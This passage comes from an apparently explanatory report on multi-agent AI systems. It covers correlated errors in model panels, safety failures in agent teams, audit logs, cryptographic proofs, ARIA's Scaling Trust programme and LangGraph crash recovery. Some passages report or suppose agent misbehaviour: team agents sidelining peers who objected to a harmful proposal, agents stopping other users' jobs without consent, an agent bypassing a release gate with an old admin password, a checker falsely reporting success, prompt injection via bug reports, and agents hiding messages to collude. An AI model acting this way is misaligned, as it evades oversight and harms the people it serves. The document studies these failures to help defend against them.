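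Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this costs a panel of nine models from seven families. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges contains about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The measured φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. Applied to the five voters above, the same correlation gives a rough idea of the damage. Suppose all five make the same judgment in 39% of cases and judge independently in the rest. The majority then errs in 0.39 × 10% + 0.61 × 0.86% ≈ 4.4% of cases, which is better than one voter but five times as bad as the independent panel.

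That calculation assumes equally good voters. Real panels also include weaker models, and their votes can drag down the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found this in a panel of fifteen models:

| Task | Judges | Majority correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another, first set (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same, second set (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
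| Which of two explanations fits a story (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Questions on Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Kohli estimated that independent judges would have scored about 94% on the first task. Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps between actual accuracy and the accuracy estimated for independent judges. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions in that set.

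These comparisons are somewhat unfair to panels, because the researchers picked the best model after seeing the results. A company that doesn't know which model is best for its work may be safer with a vote than with a model picked at random. Kohli also counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed with each other, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

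The legal questions had definite answers, and at least one of the fifteen models gave the right one 98.4% of the time, but the vote did not always select it. On other questions, every model is wrong. If this happens in a share β of cases, no vote among the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3%. A buyer who looks only at how often two models err together will therefore underestimate how often the whole panel does. Seventeen problems are few, and a mistake in the answer key would also count as a joint failure, but Chen found a similar pattern in programming tasks.

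Shared errors weaken Byzantine agreement too. Castro and Liskov assume that machines fail independently, and they advise giving each one different software, a different password and a different administrator. Suppose the shop has four agents approve every release and assumes that at most one is faulty. If all four run the same model and read the same bug report, a hidden instruction in the report can mislead all of them. A fifth agent would not help much. The shop would gain more from a different kind of check, such as a program that recalculates a hundred past refunds under the new rule and compares the results with the finance department's manual calculations.

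### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents in a team usually divide the work instead of all answering the same question, so no one may be responsible for the finished system even if someone is responsible for each part. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 business tasks. The teams did better on business goals but followed the model developer's published rules of conduct less closely. In a simulated consultancy, some agents refused to work on a harmful proposal. The others stopped emailing them and finished it without them, so their objections did not act as a veto.

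Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated the causes. They gave the same software job either to one agent or to a team made up of a project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The manager split the job into eight parts, and the coders worked in a shared folder without messaging each other. Srinivasan and colleagues used two jobs, each with a safety goal and a business goal that could not both be met:

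- A program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many would have cost at least $1,445 per patient.
- A program had to recommend 50 news articles, with no more than 5% misinformation and at least five million views. The most popular articles were mostly false.

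The results therefore show which goal each team sacrificed, and Srinivasan and colleagues took the single agent's choice as the standard. On the sepsis job, teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models they tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the news job, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company cannot predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone or how a team behaves on another job.

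Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for bystanders being less likely to help when others are present. To look for something similar, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all of this less often. When they saw a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away, or say that it was someone else's to fix. This is partly a side effect of developers training agents to stay within their assigned task.

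Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the plain team did. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, only 4 points of that difference remained, so these behaviours account statistically for 84% of it. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody assigned the behaviours at random and the model that labelled the records knew how each run had ended, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news job, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference, which could be due to chance.

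The remedies are better evidence, because Srinivasan and colleagues did assign those at random. The table gives the estimated gain over the plain team in percentage points, across all five models:

| | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for the whole team | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
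| Safety lead and specification together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Naming a safety lead made testing and repairs more common. The specification did not have this effect, and seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious. Using both was the most reliable remedy, although it still did worse than a single agent on the news job. On the sepsis job it did better than a single agent, which also means that the hospital would have paid more for treatment.

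The group chat helped some models a great deal and others not at all. On the sepsis job, it gained 54 points with Mythos Preview and lost 3 with Claude Opus 4.6. Critique did not reliably help either, whether the coders reviewed each other, each had a personal reviewer, or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system did not change this. On the sepsis job, neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety nor requiring them to report concerns to the manager closed the gap.

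All the teams ran Claude models and nobody was trying to deceive them, so the size of these effects may differ elsewhere. But the shop has the same weakness, because neither Ines's agent nor Viktor's is assigned to test whether customers get the right refunds when the new refund rule and the new database library are used together.

Copying the remedy would conflict with the rule that each agent should hold only the authority it needs. An attacker who took control of a safety lead that can edit every file could damage every file. It would be safer for the shop to let the lead block a release but not change it, and to leave the repair to the team whose code is at fault. However, Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with only a veto, and part of the benefit may have come from the lead's own repairs.

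### One agent for each person or one for all

Unlike members of a team, agents that serve different people may share a resource but no common goal. Suppose Ines's and Viktor's agents share an allowance of 100 paid requests a day and each has a task that needs 60. If both start at once and use the allowance equally, each gets 50 and neither finishes. Unlike in the release queue analysed with Pact, this can happen without either agent exaggerating its needs, if they start before settling who goes first. Agents can also use too little of a shared resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups that left capacity unused although the agents had evidence that it had grown.

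Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared separate agents with a common one in 77 simulated scenarios. In each, either one coordinator acted for all the users, or every user had an agent and these agents could send each other messages. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, except that the last applies to every model tested there:

| Users share | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents |
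|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for computing jobs | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| A group order or booking | One user's explicit request honoured | About twice as often as by separate agents | |

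The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents in large groups never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually ended with a higher total value, so a score for the whole group can reward an agent for interfering with others' jobs.

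For four of the five models at the clinic, agents that could not message each other did as well as or better than those that could, since they still shared patient notes and the calendar. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's agents failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but none used them to book an appointment. Clearer rules solved most of this problem. When every agent was told to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives, the separate agents succeeded 95.3% of the time, more than the coordinator had without these instructions.

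The group orders failed because of something close to a stale read. A user's request almost always went to the agent that later placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context before checkout in only 47–67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed runs with a guard, ordinary code that blocked checkout while messages were unread. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns with the guard, compared with 45.5% of unchanged reruns. Letting only a designated lead check out did no better than rerunning without changes.

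A coordinator avoids many such problems because it has every request in one context, but that also makes it a single target. Because it holds permissions for all its users, a hidden instruction in one user's file could affect everyone. It may also reveal one user's information to another, which separate agents cannot do if they never receive that information.

The coordinator must also decide whose work matters more. In the experiments this was relatively easy, because users described their jobs honestly and the researchers had assigned each job a value. In the shop, a coordinator that accepted every claim of urgency would reward exaggeration, just as the release queue does. One that maximised total value might put off the same small team every day. The head of engineering can set a policy for such conflicts and hear complaints about it. Nobody has that authority over both the shop and the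 card processor, and neither company would accept a coordinator that the other controls. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that systems that arise without a designer may have no lead. They cite Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) for the finding that agents with incompatible goals can readily escalate into a turf war.

Teams may be able to get much of the coordinator's advantage without handing over so much power. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues gave the teams a lead that had no jobs of its own, while each user kept a separate agent. Even a lead that could only give advice improved the results at every team size. When this lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight users did better than the coordinator. In the merge queue, Opus 5's agents needed no lead once they knew the release manager's order of priority. Until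 then, they had lacked a decision about which work to drop. One person can make that decision and ordinary code can apply it, while each agent keeps to its own user's data and permissions.

These agents were willing to follow the advice. A self-interested agent might not be, so the shop's release service would have to enforce the queue's order.

### Who checks, what they check and what happens if they do not

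An instruction such as "all agents are responsible for quality" names no particular agent, no test and no consequence. A protocol can specify all of these before the work starts. For the shop's two releases, it could say:

| What needs checking | Who does it | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| The new refund rule and the new library together pay the right sums on a hundred past refunds | A test agent that the head of engineering names, which wrote neither change | The release service refuses both releases |
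| Viktor's agent has received every message about checkout before it restarts the service | The release service | It refuses the restart |
| The day's releases fit into the available testing time | The head of engineering sets the order, and the release service applies it | Yesterday's order of priority stays in force, and the last releases wait |

Each check has one owner and covers something that ordinary code can measure or a person can decide. The refund check is the most important because it tests the two changes together. Running it on past refunds matters too, since a program can pass tests on each part and still fail on real data, as the sepsis programs did.

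The last column has to state a default, because silence is otherwise ambiguous. Lamport and colleagues had their generals retreat if the commander sent no order. For the shop, refusing is usually the safe default, but it means that a crashed test agent halts both teams. The protocol should therefore also set a deadline, perhaps thirty minutes, after which a named deputy runs the check. If the deputy fails too, a person decides. When waiting is dangerous, for example because a fault is charging customers twice, the head of engineering could allow a release first and require the check within the hour, with an automatic return to the old version if no result arrives.

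A named checker can still skip the work and report success, so the release service should not accept "refunds checked" as proof. It could run the hundred calculations itself, or require the individual results and the exact version of the code that produced them.

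## Records and proofs that outsiders can check

If the release service runs the refund check itself, Viktor can inspect how it does so, but the card processor can't, because the shop owns the service, the machine it runs on and the log it writes. Suppose the shop has promised the processor that no new version of checkout will go live until a person has approved it and the refund check has passed. After a dispute, the processor asks for evidence that the shop kept this promise throughout November.

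An ordinary log is weak evidence for this because anyone with administrator access can edit it, and in this dispute the shop itself is under suspicion. The log still helps the shop's engineers find honest mistakes.

### What a record should contain

A log that nobody can alter is still useless if it leaves out what an investigator needs. For one release, a useful record could look like this:

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
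|---|---|---|
| Principal | Ines | For whom the agent acted |
| Delegation chain | Ines, planning agent, release agent | How the authority reached the agent |
| Inputs read | deploy.yaml, version 41; results of the refund check | Whether the agent relied on outdated or untrusted data |
| Action and outcome | Publish checkout 5.3; succeeded at 14:07 | What changed |
| Approval | Head of engineering, 14:02, for checkout 5.3 | Whether a person approved this exact version |
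| Policy version | Release rules, version 12 | Which rules applied at the time |

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that checks agents' actions, requires most of these fields. It also requires a record of every action that the software refuses or postpones. A run of refusals may be the first sign of a compromised agent. The required fields include the rule behind each decision but not the rule's version, so an auditor might judge a November release by December's rules. They also include the person, the service account and the acting agent, but not the agents between them.

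### Signed receipts

A signed receipt is a record with a cryptographic signature, and its value depends on who holds the key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program around the model runs each tool call and adds a code to the receipt, using a secret key that the model never sees. If Ines's agent reports a refund check that it never ran, it has no valid receipt to show. But verifying the code requires the same secret key, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. The method protects the shop from its own agents but does little for the card processor. A public-key signature, like the one on an A2A agent card, avoids this problem because checking it does not require the private key.

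The signer can be the agent's own process, a gateway that the operator runs, or an independent witness. *Notarized Agents* (2026) ranks signing by the agent's process as the weakest option. A gateway's signature protects against a compromised agent but not against a dishonest operator. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, makes the same objection to receipts from AI providers, since the party that might cheat also signs them. Independent witnesses are still rare. Pipelock, one of the products that *Notarized Agents* surveys, signs at the operator's gateway and has only planned an independent witness.

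*Notarized Agents* proposes that the receiver of an action sign for it instead. When the shop's refund agent sends the card processor a payment request, the processor would return a signed receipt. The shop could not forge the receipt, but two companies could still agree on a false one to deceive a third.

Signatures do not reveal deletions. The shop could remove the receipt for an unapproved release and hand over all the others, and every signature would still be valid.

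### Logs built on hash trees

To expose deletions, the log has to link its records. It can do this with hashes, the short codes that let Agora's agents confirm they hold the same document. With a good hash function, nobody knows how to find two different texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before it, so any change to an old record alters every later hash. But to show that one record belongs to the chain, the shop may have to provide a hash for every record after it.

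A hash tree, or Merkle tree, makes this much shorter. With eight records it looks like this:

```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of record 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and so on up to the root, which depends on every record. (Real logs mark records and pairs of hashes differently, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a record.) The shop signs the root together with the number of records and sends both to the card processor.

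Suppose record 3 is the release of checkout 5.3. To show that it is in the log, the shop sends the record and the three hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The card processor then takes four steps:

1. It hashes record 3, which gives h3.
2. It hashes h3 and h4 together, which gives h34.
3. It hashes h12 and h34 together, which gives h1234.
4. It hashes h1234 and h5678 together and compares the result with the signed root.

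Each added level doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so a proof for a log of n records needs about log₂ n hashes. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty hashes are enough for a million records. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

The card processor can also check that the shop has only added to the log. Suppose it kept the root from when the log had six records. That root was the hash of h1234 and h56. Now that there are eight records, the shop sends h1234, h56 and h78. The card processor checks that the first two produce the old root and that all three produce the new one. If the shop has altered record 3 since then, h1234 has changed, and the shop cannot find hashes that fit both roots. The check reveals that the shop rewrote the log, but not which record it changed or what that record contained before.

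This works only if someone outside the shop kept an earlier root. If the shop publishes a root every hour, it can still rewrite the records of the past hour. It could also keep two logs and show one to the card processor and the other to an auditor, which is a Byzantine fault. Each log would pass every check until the processor and the auditor compared roots. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a program that holds an agent's keys and keeps a hash chain of the agent's actions. To guard against both problems, the program puts the latest hash into every request it signs, so each service the agent calls holds a copy, and it periodically registers the hash with an independent transparency service.

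No such log can show an action that never passed through it. Suppose Viktor's agent finds an old administrator password and restarts checkout directly on the cluster. The restart bypasses the release service, so the service writes no record. The root depends only on the records, so the restart does not change it, and all the checks succeed.

*Agent Authenticator* narrows this gap, because services that require its signature will refuse calls that bypass it. File edits on the agent's own machine need no signature, so the log can include them only as reports from the agent's software, and it labels them as such. An administrator can also switch the program off. Outsiders can see that it stopped, because its regular signed signal stops too, but they cannot see what the agent did while it was off. To find unrecorded actions, they need a second source, such as receipts signed by other companies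 or the cluster's own count of restarts.

### Hardware attestation

The shop could also run a modified release service that records approvals nobody gave. Hardware attestation addresses this problem. Some chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. If the release service runs in one, the card processor can check it as follows:

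1. The card processor sends a random number, so that the shop cannot replay an old answer.
2. The chip hashes the release service's code and signs this hash, the random number and the service's public key. The chip's signing key traces back to its manufacturer.
3. The card processor verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of code it has reviewed.
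4. From then on, it accepts only receipts that the service has signed with the matching private key.

The card processor then knows that the reviewed code produced the receipts, but not whether the code has errors or whether someone can change the cluster by another route. It also has to rely on the chip's manufacturer, which Song says involves trusting the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Physical access helps an attacker further. ARIA cites research in which Zonenberg and colleagues used a focused ion beam to extract secrets from a chip's memory. Physical access matters here because the shop being checked may have the machine in its own building.

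The software still runs directly on the chip, so attestation needs far less extra computation than a cryptographic proof, but it requires suitable hardware. Song notes that, for AI models, attestation ties a provider to certain graphics processors (GPUs) and does not extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium. ARIA considers secure hardware practical today but weaker than cryptography, and suggests it for low-stakes exchanges.

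### Zero-knowledge proofs

The shop could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that every release in November had an approval and a passed refund check, without revealing the records or relying on a chip. It would prove a statement such as "I know a set of records with this root, and every release among them satisfies version 12 of the release rules."

Software turns the check into a large system of equations. The shop commits to all the intermediate values, for example with a hash tree, and then answers random tests of the equations. If any equation does not hold, the shop will almost certainly fail a test. Random masking hides the values. The card processor has to trust the mathematics and the program that verifies the proof, and it still depends on the log being complete.

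A rough estimate suggests that such a proof is practical. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) measured 2.8 microseconds to prove one basic step of the BLAKE3 hash function. A million one-kilobyte records need about 17 million steps, which would take about 48 seconds to prove. The full proof would take longer, because this estimate leaves out part of the proof and all the approval signatures, and Solberg's system is not zero-knowledge.

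Most research on proofs for AI concerns a much larger calculation, that of the model itself. It aims to show that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular prompt, since customers cannot otherwise tell whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model. Proving has become much faster:

| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
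| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token | Not given | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| Anthropic's FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 16 billion active per token | About 111 tokens per second in batches | 18.8 MB | Yes |

The first row comes from *DiFR* (2025) and the other two from Solberg. Sable is more than 100,000 times as fast per token as the system in the first row, even with a larger model. The comparison somewhat favors Sable, since it processes the whole text at once and hides nothing. FlashProve's default proof covers only the token that follows a 1,024-token text.

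Even so, producing one of Sable's proofs takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. It costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, and checking it takes at least 19 seconds on one processor core. The shop could pay for this in a disputed case, but proofs for an agent that makes a thousand such model calls a day would cost $64 a day. Proofs can be very small. *NanoZK* (2026) produced one of under 4 kilobytes for each half of a model layer, although it tested layers far narrower than those of current large models.

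These proofs also need exact whole-number arithmetic. Models normally run on rounded decimals, and their results vary slightly with the hardware. The provider therefore has to serve a whole-number version of the model, and Solberg's version chose the same next token as the original in only 86.3% of cases.

Checking random samples of the original calculation avoids both problems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) puts a model's intermediate values into a hash tree and then reveals the values along one path through the network. Building the tree takes 5.8 milliseconds, while the older zero-knowledge system zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a proof. But the verifier can see the sampled values, and checking one path may miss an error elsewhere.

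Song combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. If a provider falsifies a share σ of the work and the proof checks k random samples, all of them miss the fraud with probability

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

For σ = 0.5 and k = 105 this is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have less than one chance in a trillion of succeeding. However, with these settings a provider can skip just under half of the work every time and still pass. Catching a provider that skips a tenth requires 691 samples and 6.6 times as much proving work. Song has not yet completed the zero-knowledge proof for the fastest version.

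A proof of the model's calculation often doesn't establish what people sharing infrastructure need to know. If a bug report contains a hidden instruction and Ines's agent follows it, the proof will show only that the right model produced the harmful tool call. It also doesn't show whether the tools returned true information, which Song explicitly excludes. Such proofs would help if the shop and the card processor agreed to let a particular model decide disputed refunds. For the promise about releases, it is easier and more useful to prove that the gate followed its rules, because the gate is ordinary code.

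### Privacy

A detailed audit record also contains a lot of private information. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* calls for recording the agent's accumulated context at the time of each decision. For the refund agent, that could include a customer's complaint and order history. An append-only log would keep them forever, even if the customer had a right to have them deleted.

The shop can instead store the text elsewhere and put only its hash in the log. It has to add a long random number to each text before hashing it, because outsiders could otherwise find the text by hashing their guesses. A refund of up to €60 can have only 6,000 values, and a computer can hash all of them in an instant. The shop reveals a record by handing over the text and the number. It can delete a record by destroying both, and the hash tree remains valid.

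After that, nobody can check what the record said, so the shop could destroy evidence of a broken rule and claim it was protecting privacy. A fixed retention period, long enough for disputes to arise, would make this harder.

Zero-knowledge proofs reduce the conflict because the card processor learns only whether the shop kept the rule. But someone has to decide in advance what to prove. If customers receive wrong refunds for a reason that no rule covered, investigators will need the records themselves. Proofs without masking also leak information. Solberg warns that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

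ARIA suggests "verifiable forgetting", in which an agent that receives confidential data later proves that it has deleted the data. Cryptography alone cannot rule out a second copy, so the recipient would have to keep the data inside trusted hardware from the start, and the sender would again have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

Scaling Trust aims to let agents produce and check such evidence themselves when their principals have no reason to trust one another. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) lists a budget of £49.8 million. ARIA's thesis is that agents can make it much cheaper to find partners, negotiate and enforce agreements, and that cryptography and secure hardware can make this safe. ARIA works on coordination between agents and leaves it to industry to make them capable and faithful to their users.

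The programme has three tracks:

- **Arena:** open competitions in which agents have to complete tasks while others attack them.
- **Tooling:** open-source software that helps agents turn a user's wishes into a security policy, negotiate a shared policy, choose or design a protocol, and report what happened.
- **Fundamental research:** definitions and proofs about the security of agents, including ways to verify events in the physical world.

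ARIA wants the research to replace empirical guarantees with theory-driven ones. Developers now mostly test an agent by attacking it and fixing whatever goes wrong. A theory-driven guarantee would cover every attack within stated assumptions, as Dongol's theorem on prompt injection does. ARIA also hopes for impossibility results, which can save developers from pursuing designs that cannot work. One example is the proof by Peters-Gill and colleagues that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the group.

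As of December 2026, most of the programme is still ahead:

| Part | Done | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary projects | 14 short projects, all completed by February 2026 | None |
| Arena | A demonstration and an initial specification | Opening in early 2027, with an initial prize pool of £8 million |
| Tooling | Seven projects funded and under way | Finished tools, with a call for production versions and pilots around mid-2027 |
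| Fundamental research | Two teams funded | Three research centres and further teams |

ARIA originally planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026. It will be a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Red teams will earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design.

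ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the seven tooling projects, which include software that reasons about security protocols, manufacturing data for agents, and watermarks in the movements of robots. Samuele Marro, whose preliminary project dealt with contracts between agents, now leads a project on designing interaction protocols automatically. One of the two research teams works on "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof along with each answer.

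The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which has a £2.4 million grant, aims to extend the programme's use of proofs to companies' claims about their products. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) gives the example of a steel company that wants to prove its steel is low-carbon. The company would link each authenticated bank transaction to an invoice with emissions data. A zero-knowledge proof would then establish that it bought hydrogen and renewable electricity but no coke, without disclosing its accounts.

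The proof would be only as reliable as the bank, the suppliers' data and any sensors. Like an audit log, it would also miss activity outside its records, such as coke that the company bought through another firm's account. Kleppmann acknowledges one version of this problem, which is that the company must also prove it is not reselling someone else's steel. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* hypothesizes that such proofs will help agents reach agreements they otherwise could not. *From Conversations to Commitments* offers slight evidence against assuming this, since it found no measurable benefit from sharing signed records in its prototype.

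The thesis also assumes that work on coordination can make progress "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". This is right for enforcement, because a spending limit holds whatever the model does. It is much less convincing for an agent that has to work out what its user wants and negotiate on that basis. If Ines's agent misunderstands the refund rule, it can negotiate a protocol that runs correctly but pays the wrong amounts. ARIA itself asks how to avoid losing control of agents whose goals are badly specified, which is an alignment question.

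Cryptography can also make oversight harder. The thesis lists hidden communication among the new abilities agents could use, and warns that agents with cryptographic skills might collude against people. Agents that can hide messages in ordinary text could keep a perfect audit log and still coordinate in secret. ARIA names surveillance as another risk, because making the physical world easier to verify also makes people easier to watch. It plans an oversight board and a ban on uses that could lead to surveillance.

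The Arena could provide evidence that is missing today, because its agents will face opponents who adapt and have money to gain. It will score usefulness and security separately, so an agent cannot win by refusing everything. But surviving a season shows only that those red teams did not break the agent in the time they had. Teams may also tune their agents to the Arena's economy, and ARIA still lists the move from its challenges to real use as an open question.

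## What existing orchestration frameworks already guarantee

Most of ARIA's tools are still in development, so a team that wants coordinated agents today will usually start with an existing orchestration framework, a software library that divides work among agents and runs them. These frameworks recover well from crashes, but they mainly protect their own records of a job. Those records don't include deploy.yaml or the cluster, where Ines's and Viktor's agents collide.

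### How LangGraph runs and saves a job

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, treats a job as a graph with three parts, according to its *Graph API* documentation. The state is a shared snapshot of the job. Nodes are functions that read the state, call a model or run ordinary code, and return updates. Edges determine which node runs next. The job advances in super-steps. All the nodes due in a super-step start from the same state and may run in parallel, and LangGraph applies their updates when the super-step ends.

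Suppose the shop uses one graph to prepare a release. Two nodes investigate in parallel, and a third then publishes the new version:

```
class State(TypedDict):
    version:  str
    findings: Annotated[list[str], operator.add]

def payments(state):
    return {"findings": ["refund rule is wrong"]}

def platform(state):
    return {"findings": ["database library is outdated"]}
```

The function operator.add is a reducer, which merges updates into the existing value. Here it joins lists, so both findings survive. A component called a checkpointer saves the state after every super-step:

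| Saved after | version | findings | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 5.2 | None | payments and platform |
| First super-step | 5.2 | Both findings | release |
| Second super-step | 5.3 | Both findings | None |

If the platform node fails after the payments node has finished, LangGraph does not repeat the payments node. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that LangGraph saves each node's result separately as soon as the node finishes. Developers can choose when it saves full checkpoints. In "sync" mode, it saves each checkpoint before the next super-step begins. In "async" mode, it saves while the next super-step runs, so a crash can lose the latest checkpoint. In "exit" mode, it saves only when the run stops, so a crash before then loses everything since the start.

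Developers can also rerun a job from an old checkpoint, which repeats all later model calls and requests to outside services. If one of those requests issued a refund, the customer may receive it twice.

### Conflicts that a reducer cannot settle

The version field has no reducer to merge concurrent updates, so LangGraph stops with an error if two nodes return a new version in the same super-step. LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE* recommends adding a reducer, but that helps only if the developer knows a correct way to merge the values. For example, the payments node might build version 5.3 with the refund correction while the platform node builds 5.4 with the new library but without the correction. A reducer that keeps the higher number would select 5.4 and lose the correction without raising an error.

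A reducer can also preserve every update and still produce a result that breaks a rule. If 100 paid requests remain and two nodes each use 60, adding up their updates correctly gives 100 − 60 − 60 = −20, which means the agents have exceeded the allowance. Lyu and colleagues point out that predefined merges suit only operations whose order does not matter and cannot protect rules that span several items.

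Nodes can also read outdated data. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, ran a LangGraph job in which one node edited a text while another summarised it. The job saved a summary of the old text and reported no error. Khan writes that a reducer removes both this fault and the error about simultaneous writes. But a reducer only merges what the nodes return, so it cannot update a summary already written from the old text. Adding an edge that makes the summary wait for the edit would be safer.

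Reducers also apply only within one job's state. If Ines's and Viktor's agents run in separate graphs, LangGraph doesn't compare their changes to deploy.yaml.

### Resuming after a crash

After a crash, LangGraph restarts the interrupted node from the beginning, not from the line where it stopped, so it can repeat writes the node had already made. Whether this does harm depends on the kind of write. Lyu and colleagues distinguish blind writes, which set a value regardless of what was there before, from read-modify-writes, which build on the existing value. Setting the version to 5.3 a second time changes nothing, but adding a €20 refund a second time gives the customer €40.

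LangChain's *Durable execution* advises developers to wrap each outside action in a "task". LangGraph saves the task's result and reuses it when the node runs again. But if the program crashes after a payment goes through and before LangGraph saves the result, the task will run again, so the developer still needs an idempotency key to prevent a second payment.

Timeouts create the same danger. Since LangGraph 1.2, developers can give a node a time limit, and a retry policy reruns the node after a timeout by default. LangGraph discards any state updates from the attempt that timed out, but it cannot undo a payment that the attempt already sent.

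Version 1.2 also added error handlers, which run once all retries have failed and which LangChain recommends for sagas. In an example in LangChain's *Fault tolerance*, one node reserves stock and the next fails to charge the customer. The handler then sets the job's status to "compensated" and moves on to the final node without releasing the stock. The example is only meant to show how handlers work, but it also shows that the framework doesn't undo earlier steps by itself. The developer has to write the compensating action in the handler.

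Durable-execution engines such as Temporal specialise in this kind of recovery. Developers divide a job into a workflow, which makes the decisions, and activities, which do things that can fail or have outside effects:

1. The workflow requests an activity, such as publishing a release.
2. A worker machine carries it out, and Temporal records the result in the workflow's history.
3. If the machine running the workflow crashes, another machine runs the workflow's code again from the beginning.
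4. Whenever the code reaches an activity whose result is in the history, Temporal supplies that result and does not run the activity again.

This works only if the workflow makes the same decisions each time it receives the same results. Model calls therefore belong in activities, since a model may answer differently on a second attempt. Temporal can also run LangGraph jobs. It then handles recovery, so developers do not need a separate checkpoint database, according to Temporal's *LangGraph integration*.

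An activity can still run twice if the machine crashes before reporting its result. AWS's durable-execution software runs each step at least once by default, and AWS recommends switching to at most once for actions such as charging a card. But then a crash may mean the charge never happens. Where the payment service accepts idempotency keys, using one allows the step to be retried without charging the card twice.

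Neither Temporal nor LangGraph prevents two jobs from overwriting the same outside file. The shop could send every change to deploy.yaml through a single Temporal workflow that handles one request at a time. That would order the writes, but the workflow would still have to compare versions to detect a change based on an outdated copy of the file.

### Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Claude Code

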